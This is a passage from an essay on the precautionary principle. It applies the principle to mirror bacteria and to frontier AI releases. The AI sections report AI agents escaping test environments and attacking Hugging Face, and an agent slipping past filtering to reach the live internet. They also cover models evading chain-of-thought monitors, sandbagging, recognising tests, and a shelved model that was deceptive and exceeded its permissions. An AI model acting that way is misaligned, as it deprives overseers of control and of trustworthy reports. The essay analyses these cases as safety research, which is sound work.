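The Rio wording, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference, is weak. It rules out one excuse for doing nothing, but a government could still do nothing for another reason. Critics call it trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. But regulators have made a similar demand in practice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, where officials disregarded the danger to people's lungs until scientists had proved the connection, which was often too late.

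The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists drew up in Wisconsin, goes much further. It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, however small, and it requires the proponent of an activity to prove that the activity is safe. The proof does not have to be absolutely certain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proponent must show safety to some threshold, whereas opponents previously had to show danger to some threshold. But the Wingspread Statement does not say what the threshold is, so the burden on the proponent could be light or very heavy.

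There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the proponent. If a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker has an incentive not to look for problems. The proponent is also the one who wants to expose others to the risk. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, base the whole principle on modern societies' wish to avoid imposing risks on people who have not agreed to them. They discuss the comparison with Russian roulette, which a person may perhaps play alone but not with the gun at someone else's head, however many empty chambers it has.

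### Sunstein's paralysis objection

The law professor Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that a strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because in the cases that matter every option creates risk, including doing nothing. Suppose a regulator keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has proved it safe. This protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die of the disease it treats. Approving the drug and withholding it both threaten people's health, so the principle forbids both.

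Sunstein attributed the principle's popularity to how people think about risk. They notice the danger in front of them and overlook the dangers of preventing it. They also mind losses more than they value equal gains, and tend to assume nature is benign.

Sunstein's objection works against the Wingspread Statement's wording. A ban on mirror bacteria might delay a useful drug, which is a threat of harm to human health, so the Statement, taken literally, would require precautions against the ban. The ban could still be right, because a delayed drug is a much smaller harm than a worldwide epidemic among plants, animals and people. Sunstein also thought it sensible to spend money on preventing a small chance of disaster. But his objection means that anyone arguing for a ban has to compare the harms on each side.

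Some defenders of the principle try to avoid this comparison. Some suggest that precaution should apply only when the evidence of danger passes a fixed minimum. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, answers that the contradiction returns whenever the evidence of harm from the precaution passes the same minimum. Others argue that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But regulating is also an act, so a government whose regulation kills people has caused harm too.

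### Gardiner's four conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied to such criticism in 2006 by restricting the principle to cases where it is most plausible. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule, since following it would mean giving up a large and nearly certain gain to avoid a very unlikely outcome that is only slightly worse. John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, had suggested three conditions under which it makes sense, and Gardiner adopted them. The decision-maker must have no reliable knowledge of the probabilities and must care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must risk unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner also required the feared outcomes to be realistic.

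Mirror life meets the condition about probabilities well. Nobody has observed a mirror organism, and according to the notes of a British expert meeting in January 2025, many of the risks would remain unknown unless mirror life came into being. Scientists know some relevant facts, for instance about how immune systems respond to mirror proteins, but not enough to tell whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 0.001%.

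The claim that people care little about the possible gains is more debatable. If chemists can make the same drugs in other ways, mirror bacteria offer little that anyone needs. But someone who wants to understand the origin of life might care a great deal about creating them, and people are bad at foreseeing a technology's uses. Recombinant DNA had no practical uses in 1974 either. Still, unknown benefits are a weak reason to take this risk, because nobody has given grounds for expecting them to be nearly as large as the possible harm.

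The worst case would certainly be unacceptable, so most of the disagreement is about whether it is realistic. Adamala and colleagues described a mechanism, supported parts of it with experiments, and changed their minds even though doing so went against their interests as researchers. This is enough to show that the threat is credible, but not that it is probable. Gardiner's argument requires a realistic threat, so it would no longer apply if later experiments showed that mirror cells could not grow in living hosts.

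Steel describes Gardiner's rule as requiring a precaution that is sure to avoid catastrophe, and a ban on mirror life may not meet that requirement. The RAND strategy warns that some scientists might build a mirror organism anyway because they reject the concerns or believe they can control it. If so, the worst outcome is the same with or without a ban, and maximin gives no reason to prefer the ban. A ban would surely make the catastrophe less likely, but preferring it for that reason relies on a judgment about probabilities, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

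Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. When a precaution requires giving up almost nothing and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, nearly any sensible rule would lead us to take it, and most real policies involve harder choices. Steel is right that Gardiner's principle gives little guidance when the benefits are large. But it can still be worth pointing out an easy decision, because capable scientists hoped for years to create mirror life before anyone examined the danger thoroughly.

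### Steel's tests of consistency and efficiency

Steel wants a principle that also works in harder cases. He keeps the Rio idea that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction about serious threats, and adds that precautions must be proportional, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution among those that pass that test.

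Consistency helps to set the level of evidence that the precautionary principle should require. A rule against anything that might conceivably cause a global catastrophe would forbid both creating mirror bacteria and banning them, because someone could conceive of a future plague that only a drug made by the bacteria would cure. A rule that requires a credible scientific mechanism supports the ban without contradicting itself, because there is such a mechanism for harm from mirror bacteria but none, so far, for a global catastrophe caused by not creating them. Steel advises choosing the least demanding standard of evidence that gives a consistent result, so that critics can't delay precautions by asking for more and more proof.

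A ban on all mirror chemistry would prevent mirror life but also block useful medicines, so it fails the efficiency test if a narrower ban would work about as well. The recommendation to restrict only mirror organisms and a few precursors is therefore the right kind of policy. It is harder to say whether it restricts the right precursors. If regulators restrict only those close to a finished cell, a careless or hostile group could legally do most of the work of building one. Each earlier precursor they restrict adds a little protection but stops more harmless research.

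Steel's tests meet Sunstein's objection better than Gardiner's restriction does, because applying them requires examining the harm a precaution may cause. People must still judge what counts as a credible mechanism, and two dangers can both be credible even if one is far more likely than the other.

### Taleb and the risk of ruin

All these replies treat precaution as something to balance against other aims. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argued that some risks should not be balanced at all. They would apply the principle only where harm could spread through a whole system and end in ruin, such as human extinction. In those cases, they argued, nobody should act without "scientific near-certainty" of safety, and whoever proposes the action must establish it. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis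 for local harms, including those from small amounts of nuclear power.

One argument from Taleb and colleagues is that a small chance of ruin matters more when it is repeated, because a gambler who loses everything cannot return to the table. If a civilization takes 10,000 risks, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%, even though each risk looks tolerable on its own. After 50,000 such risks, it is more than 99%. The reasoning that justified the first risk would also justify the next, so they conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

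The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the risks never shrink. If each risk were half as large as the one before, starting at 1 in 10,000, the cumulative risk would never exceed 1 in 5,000, however long the series. The argument is a good reason to judge a policy by all the decisions it would allow and to insist that risks fall over time, but it doesn't show that a single small risk is as bad as certain ruin.

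Their other argument is that ruin is infinitely bad because it lasts forever, so any probability of it above zero gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. But a one in a trillion chance of ruin would then have the same expected loss as a one in two chance, and the calculation would give no reason to prefer the smaller risk. A ban on mirror life that reduced the danger without eliminating it would appear to achieve nothing. Giving humanity's survival a very large but finite value avoids this problem, but then cost-benefit analysis applies again, with a very strict threshold.

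Critics can also object that almost any activity could be described as a risk of ruin. A new trade agreement might somehow lead to nuclear war, and so might the failure to sign it. Taleb and colleagues reply that people who raise such examples confuse local harm with harm that spreads. Someone who crosses the road badly does not cause everyone else to be run over. Scratching one's nose does not endanger the planet either, since the earth has survived trillions of small natural variations. Taleb and colleagues therefore accept treating some risks as having "practically" zero probability.

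That is sensible, but hard to reconcile with infinite losses, since even the tiniest real chance of one would be intolerable. Buffon's views on ruin had the same flaw. Tegmark and Bostrom's point about observers, from the collider debate, also counts against the appeal to the earth's long survival.

So it matters a great deal which activities count as threatening the whole system. Taleb and colleagues include genetically modified crops, because their genes can spread in the wild and farmers plant the same varieties over huge areas. Supporters say that such crops could prevent famine, and Taleb and colleagues answer that this is like urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. But Russian roulette has a known chance of killing the player, while the two sides disagree about whether the crops carry any real chance of ruin.

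The argument is more convincing for mirror bacteria. Insects, fungi and viruses can still attack a modified maize plant, whereas a mirror bacterium might escape most of its natural enemies, multiply without human help and infect many kinds of host. This mechanism makes the fear of ruin reasonable, and without a comparable one, calling an activity a risk of ruin adds very little to the case against it.

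### How much evidence would be compelling?

Adamala and colleagues did not define "compelling evidence", but other writers have suggested standards for similar cases. Rippe and Willemsen (2018), in *The Idea of Precaution*, hold that people who want to use a new biotechnology must show that serious environmental damage is "extremely improbable or scientifically absurd". Taleb and colleagues demand near-certainty. None of these writers asks for absolute certainty, which no biologist could provide about any organism, so in principle moral certainty would be enough.

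But it would have to be moral certainty of a very high degree. Suppose that mirror bacteria would save 1,000 more lives than other ways of making the same drugs, and that the worst case would kill all eight billion people. The break-even probability is then about 1 in 8 million, which is 800 times stricter than Buffon's limit of 1 in 10,000. (It would be stricter still if the calculation included other species or future generations.)

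A single safety argument could hardly justify putting the risk of catastrophe below 1 in 8 million. If the argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of catastrophe if it were unsound would have to be below 1 in 8,000. Given what scientists now believe about immune systems, there are no good grounds for a figure that low. Compelling evidence would therefore need to include several independent reasons to think mirror bacteria harmless.

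A safety case for mirror life would also have to cover what other people might do later. A laboratory might show that its own weakened strain could not survive outdoors, but this would provide little evidence about a hardier strain that someone else made by copying the method. In the reactor and collider cases, experts had to show only that a particular machine was safe, whereas a proponent of mirror life would have to show that the whole class of organisms was safe, or that nobody could turn a harmless member of it into a dangerous one.

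One might object that this makes the burden of proof impossible to meet. The most direct test would be to create a mirror bacterium and observe it, which the recommendation forbids. If no other evidence could be enough, it would be more honest to call the policy a permanent ban.

Researchers can still gather some evidence without that test by studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. Adamala and colleagues suggested such work as a way to prepare for the danger. The results might reveal a defence that works against every kind of mirror cell, or they might confirm the fears. They would probably shift opinion more easily towards danger than towards safety, because mirror cells would be safe only if every route of infection were closed.

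It is fair to ask for much stronger evidence of safety than of danger because the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. If mirror bacteria are harmless and nobody creates them, the world loses some knowledge and perhaps a cheaper way to make certain drugs, but scientists can still change their minds later. That is the option value of waiting, and keeping it means giving up unusually little while no one can build a mirror cell. It will mean giving up more if mirror molecules become important medicines and mirror bacteria are the only economical way to make them. Patients would then have a real claim against the ban. Regulators would have to weigh it, but they would still need evidence that the bacteria could not spread.

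## Releasing frontier AI models when danger cannot be ruled out

Adamala and colleagues wanted compelling evidence of safety before anyone built a mirror organism. Companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, build a model first, then test how dangerous it is and decide what protection it needs before customers may use it.

### How a capability threshold works

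A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to speed up AI research, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it could do harm while still inside the company. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

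The thresholds describe what people could do with a model. In biology, for instance, High means that a model could give meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known biological threat. Nobody can safely try this out, so OpenAI relies on substitute tests. One test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, on which the experts' most common answers score 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had declined to answer many questions fully. OpenAI counted all of those as correct, which raised the score to 90%. Astra passed the chosen mark on three of four such tests, and OpenAI treated it as High.

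Counting refusals as correct answers is a small bounding argument, like the assumption in LA-602 that any two nitrogen nuclei that touch will fuse. But it covers only one source of doubt. As OpenAI acknowledges, a test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, since someone with better prompts or more time might get more out of it. A low score therefore can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which is why developers so often say that they cannot rule a danger out.

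With a threshold, the company writes down beforehand which results will require action, much as Kent proposed for collider experiments. This makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away, although the company can still change its own policy.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. The relevant threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for people with a basic technical education. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but it could not clearly rule this out, as it had been able to do for earlier models. It therefore tightened security against theft of the model and added filters for dangerous questions about such weapons. It called the step precautionary and provisional, and kept the option of removing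 the protections if further tests cleared the model.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated its biological capability as High. OpenAI soon did the same for its next main model, GPT-5.

In the terms of the precautionary principle, both companies took mild precautions against a serious harm on weak evidence. The filters would annoy some biologists, and security would take money and time. But the companies could relax the rules if the fear proved groundless, as the US National Institutes of Health did for recombinant DNA, whereas no change of policy could have reversed the deaths if they had ignored a real danger. Such precautions are hard to object to, but neither company treated its doubt as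 a reason to keep the model off the market.

### GPT-6 Astra, from doubt to release

OpenAI faced a harder case in the summer of 2026. In July, some of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. Astra, a model in development at the time, was not involved in the attack but turned out to be very good at hacking.

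In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its Astra model. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber dangers.

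Further tests removed most of the doubt about Astra's abilities. Experts set it to work on a well-protected browser, and it built an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. In another test, on 20 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages, it found and used two more that nobody had known about. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached Critical, the first model to do so. OpenAI also said there that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the standard its framework sets for release.

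Two days later OpenAI released the model. The public version helped with defensive tasks such as checking code for weaknesses, but blocked the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak. The limits also prevented some agencies and businesses from using Astra to find their own weaknesses before attackers did, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

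"Sufficiently minimize" oddly combines two standards, making a risk as small as possible and making it small enough. The Kalkar judges asked for both the best precautions that science could identify and a remaining probability that fell as the possible harm grew. OpenAI's wording could mean the same, or only that the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI had used the same phrase for its GPT-5.6 models, which reached High but not Critical, so the wording does not become stricter as the danger grows.

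### What the tests supported

Most of the evidence for release compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI ran many of the tests, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, ran others. One of AISI's tests simulated hard hacking exercises to see whether the model would plant malicious code in software outside the exercise. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the rates.

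| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses cyber requests written to get round its training | OpenAI | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacks a forbidden target planted in a very hard hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looks for a way round a warning or an access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | 73 | 34 |
| Plants malicious code outside a simulated exercise | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
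| Obeys instructions about how to write its private reasoning | AISI | 48% | 93% |

The refusal rate is a large improvement, but Astra still did not refuse 8.5% of the requests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. This calculation overstates the danger in some ways, because OpenAI chose requests designed to defeat its models, similar attempts tend to fail together, and separate filters check the model's output. But an attacker who fails can usually try again, so developers cannot rely on refusals alone.

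The two tests of whether the model attacks forbidden targets gave opposite results. Astra did far better than its predecessor on OpenAI's test, but more than four times worse on AISI's. AISI tested Astra without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and warned that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. Clear instructions also helped a great deal. In results included in OpenAI's system card, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly forbade it. Even so, the claim that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" seems true only in some situations.

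The last row of the table concerns monitoring of the "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model like Astra writes out before it acts. Other AI systems can read it for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI found that this monitoring had become much less reliable, because Astra more often left out incriminating details and sometimes wrote no reasoning at all. In one experiment, researchers told the models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly 100% of such answers from GPT-5.6 Sol and fewer than 11% from Astra. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The admission is serious because OpenAI's thresholds depend on measuring what its models can do.

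More reassuringly, monitors that could also see Astra's actions caught almost every attempt at sabotage, although OpenAI's working system did not always treat them as urgent. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. In most of these experiments, Astra evaded the monitors because researchers had told it to.

OpenAI responded to the decline in monitoring by citing Astra's good results on tests of whether it respects restrictions, "which make us confident in still deploying this model". But a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that had three days with the model, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting. Apollo therefore considered its own low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence either way. OpenAI did check for this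 effect in its simulated coding tasks. When it left out every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags. That check is useful, but like the monitoring, it relies on the model's written reasoning, which the monitoring research had just shown to reveal less than it used to.

On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to say more about these limits, including that seeing no failures in a test does not establish reliability elsewhere. The RHIC reviewers also toned down their reassurance after the first version. Both groups deserve credit for the corrections, but they came too late for anyone who had relied on the original versions.

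### The model that OpenAI held back

At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its permissions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, she also described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. The new model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but a model that doesn't give up easily is also more likely to push past a limit.

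OpenAI released a model that had reached its highest level of danger, and withheld a later one because of how it behaved. These decisions are consistent if ability and behaviour are judged separately, because a highly capable model that respects limits can be safer than one that has started to test them. The second decision also shows that OpenAI has a real standard for release, since it withheld its own model at some commercial cost.

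It is less clear what the bar measures. The reported reason for rejecting GPT-6.1 was that it had got worse in certain respects, and the main argument for releasing GPT-6 was that it had got better. "Better than the last model" is a convenient standard because developers can measure it. But if a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one and does ten times as much damage when it does, the expected harm is five times as great, even though comparisons of behaviour would show an improvement.

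OpenAI also gave up fairly little by waiting, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and work on a successor could continue. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI kept the same underlying model for future versions and planned to find the cause of the problem and train the model to behave correctly, which is a good use of a delay. But the decision is little evidence of what OpenAI would do if holding a model back meant having nothing new to sell for a year.

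### Doubt about the danger and doubt about the safeguards

OpenAI handled uncertainty about Astra differently at two stages. In August it did not know whether Astra was dangerous, so it treated the model as dangerous. In September it went ahead with the release without knowing whether the safeguards would hold.

This can be reasonable because adding safeguards and withholding a model involve different losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unnecessary safeguards mean a loss of 1, keeping a useful model off the market a loss of 100, and a disaster a loss of 1,000. If the safeguards would prevent the disaster, they are worth adding whenever its probability exceeds 1 in 1,000. Withholding the model is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster despite the safeguards exceeds 1 in 10. Someone with consistent values would therefore add safeguards on a slight suspicion of danger but cancel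 a release only on a strong one. Rudner makes the same point about scientific hypotheses with his examples of a drug and belt buckles.

The release was also less final than the ones biologists feared, since nobody could withdraw a mirror bacterium. OpenAI runs Astra on computers it controls, so it can tighten the filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. But it could not undo an attack that had already happened or retrieve a stolen copy of the model.

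But this defence needs at least rough magnitudes, and the phrase "sufficiently minimize" gives none. If the disaster in the example meant a loss of a million instead of 1,000, the break-even probability for holding the model back would fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000. An official who has to license a reactor faces the same problem with the word "practically", but unlike a developer deciding whether to release its own model, the official does not own the reactor.

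A more serious inconsistency is in how OpenAI interprets its evidence. When it assesses what a model can do, it assumes that a model that fails a test may still have the ability. It should be equally cautious when a test finds no bad behaviour, since the test may have missed it or the model may have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI acknowledges this in the revised system card, yet it still relied on those tests to justify releasing a model that it could monitor less well. Different costs can justify tolerating more doubt at release, but they don't reduce that doubt.

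On balance, I think releasing a restricted version of Astra was defensible with respect to cyberattacks, because most of the damage they cause is limited and defenders can repair flaws.

The same reasoning would be much weaker for a model that could help someone design a new pathogen, because a single failure of the safeguards might cause a catastrophe.

### Confidence in containment

The attack on Hugging Face helps in judging how far to trust a developer's controls. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized channel and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had switched off its normal safeguards for the test and later concluded that they would have prevented the attack.

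If OpenAI is right, this is somewhat reassuring for the public, who never use a model without those safeguards, but less so about what happens inside the company. Developers sometimes have to switch a model's safeguards off to find out what it can do. They then depend on keeping the model isolated from real systems, and in July that isolation failed.

OpenAI strengthened its network controls and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI's safety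 case also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect this one, raising an alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

This is argument failure in the sense of Ord and colleagues, and it happened within weeks of an effort to prevent it. Nobody could now put the chance of a flaw in such an argument as low as 1 in 1,000. The harm was slight because a second barrier worked and the agent did nothing terrible with its access. But the monitors that caught this agent rely partly on reading its reasoning, and that method was becoming less reliable.

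OpenAI then paused training, testing and most other use of its most capable models, for the second time in three months. The pause ended on 1 October, which OpenAI disclosed three weeks later. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of its work during the pause. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of the restricted environments and succeeded, using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws and cut off internet access. It reported finding no way out that agents could "trivially exploit" without the monitors noticing.

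The pause had option value because it produced information, and OpenAI acted on it. Still, "trivially" makes the claim a modest one, and finding many holes is a reason to expect more. Earlier in the year, a review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, had found several others, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the ones that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

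### If rivals will go ahead anyway

OpenAI has written that the industry has not solved these problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The usual reason for continuing is that someone less careful would otherwise take the lead.

Anthropic adopted a version of this argument in February 2026, when its new policy dropped an earlier promise to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "that could result in a world that is less safe". Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI had reserved the right to adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised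 to announce any such change.

Whether the argument works depends on the kind of danger. Consider a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack. If he can get it from a rival's model, then withholding Astra prevents very little. But a model that escapes its developer's control is a new danger, whatever other companies do. Suppose that a reckless rival has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and that a careful company's model would have a separate 1% chance. If both go ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

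1 − 0.90 × 0.99 = 10.9%.

The careful company has added 0.9 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, almost as much as it would have added without a rival, so it cannot excuse its release by saying that the rival will release anyway.

Defenders of Anthropic's change have a better argument: a careful company at the frontier can make everyone else safer. It can study the most capable models, show that good safeguards are affordable, and be taken seriously by governments. In the example, the company's release would lower the total risk if its influence reduced the rival's risk from 10% to below about 9.1%, which is not an absurd hope. An unconditional promise to pause alone could also leave the field to the least scrupulous companies.

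Critics can answer that the benefit is speculative while the company itself creates the added risk, and that every company in the race thinks of itself as the careful one. If they all reason this way, they all go ahead, and each can blame the others. A promise to pause only when comfortably ahead also doesn't bind a company in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. The critics' case seems to me stronger as long as the company that stands to profit also estimates how much good its being in the lead does.

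The premise that rivals will not stop also needs periodic checking. The leaders of the Manhattan Project apparently neglected to check it when Germany surrendered. In September 2026 the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slower pace of development. If each of these two leading companies would slow down provided that the other did, the obstacle is the lack of an agreement, and neither can treat the other's recklessness as fixed. Florida's attorney general responded to the call from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by asking a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, and he invited Altman to support the request.

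Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such an agreement on 22 November. Developers would agree not to exceed a shared capability limit until they could monitor their models better. For example, they might first have to develop an alternative to reading the chain of thought. A shared limit would address the fear of falling behind, because no developer would have to stop alone.

Capability is difficult to measure. Among other things, Pachocki suggested testing how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But each company uses different data, and later training can make a model much more capable without changing that score, so he wanted to combine several measures. His essay did not announce any agreement between companies.

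Five days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, the replacement for the model it had shelved. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes intense competition for business customers and notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. The new model again reached Critical for cyberattacks. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public that was rated High for its ability to speed up AI development. GPT-6 Astra had been below that level eleven weeks before.

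OpenAI widened access again in December. In August it had planned to stop supplying its models to a coding service owned by SpaceX, which also develops AI, because it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of use. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the two companies reached a new agreement on 2 December, with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models. OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Astra available to the service's customers.

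## What tests and safety cases can show about an AI system

Most arguments that a new AI model is safe rely heavily on test results, as OpenAI's argument for releasing GPT-6 Astra did. Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 realistic tasks and it does nothing dangerous in any of them. The model may be harmless, but a model that does something dangerous once in 2,000 tasks on average would have a 61% chance of the same result.

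### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that the model fails on any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

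*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, 1,000 clean runs give a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every run. A board that wants to reduce that chance to 0.1% for the same bound needs more than twice as many clean runs, because ln 0.001 is about −6.9, while ln 0.05 is about −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed (95%) | Clean runs needed (99.9%) |
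|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1,000 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 (Bernoulli's example) | 3,000 | 6,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon's limit) | 30,000 | 69,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6.9 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 6.9 billion |

A developer who retrains a model after a failed test and then tests it again gets another chance to pass by luck. If twenty versions all had a failure rate of 0.3%, on average one of them would complete a 1,000-run test without a failure. A pass on the first attempt is therefore better evidence than a pass on the twentieth.

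How often people will use the model also matters. If they use it 100 million times a day, a failure rate of one in a million would mean 100 failures daily. That might be tolerable if each failure is a rude answer, but not if each is a successful cyberattack.

### A billion hours without failure

Long before AI models became powerful, Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that no available method could show that complex software was as reliable as its most critical uses required. The usual requirement for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of service.

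Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini's formula then gives a probability of

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

that it will run for another *t* hours. After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a one in 1,000 chance of lasting another million. To earn an even chance of a billion hours without failure, it would have to run for a billion hours first.

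Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less as testing goes on. In one command-and-control system, testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so some of the testing has to be repeated.

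AI developers have an advantage here, because they can run many copies of a model at once. If a task takes an hour, 1,000 copies could finish 3 million tasks in about four months. This makes a bound of one in a million feasible for some kinds of failure, if someone can reliably check 3 million results. A bound of one in a billion would take the same copies more than 300 years.

The Bayesian approach that Littlewood and Strigini preferred combines test results with what an observer already had reason to believe. In a simple version, her background knowledge counts as *m* failure-free runs. After *n* real ones, her upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(*m* + *n*). To support a bound of one in a million with 1,000 tests, she would need background knowledge equivalent to almost 3 million runs, so nearly all of her confidence would come from what she believed before the test.

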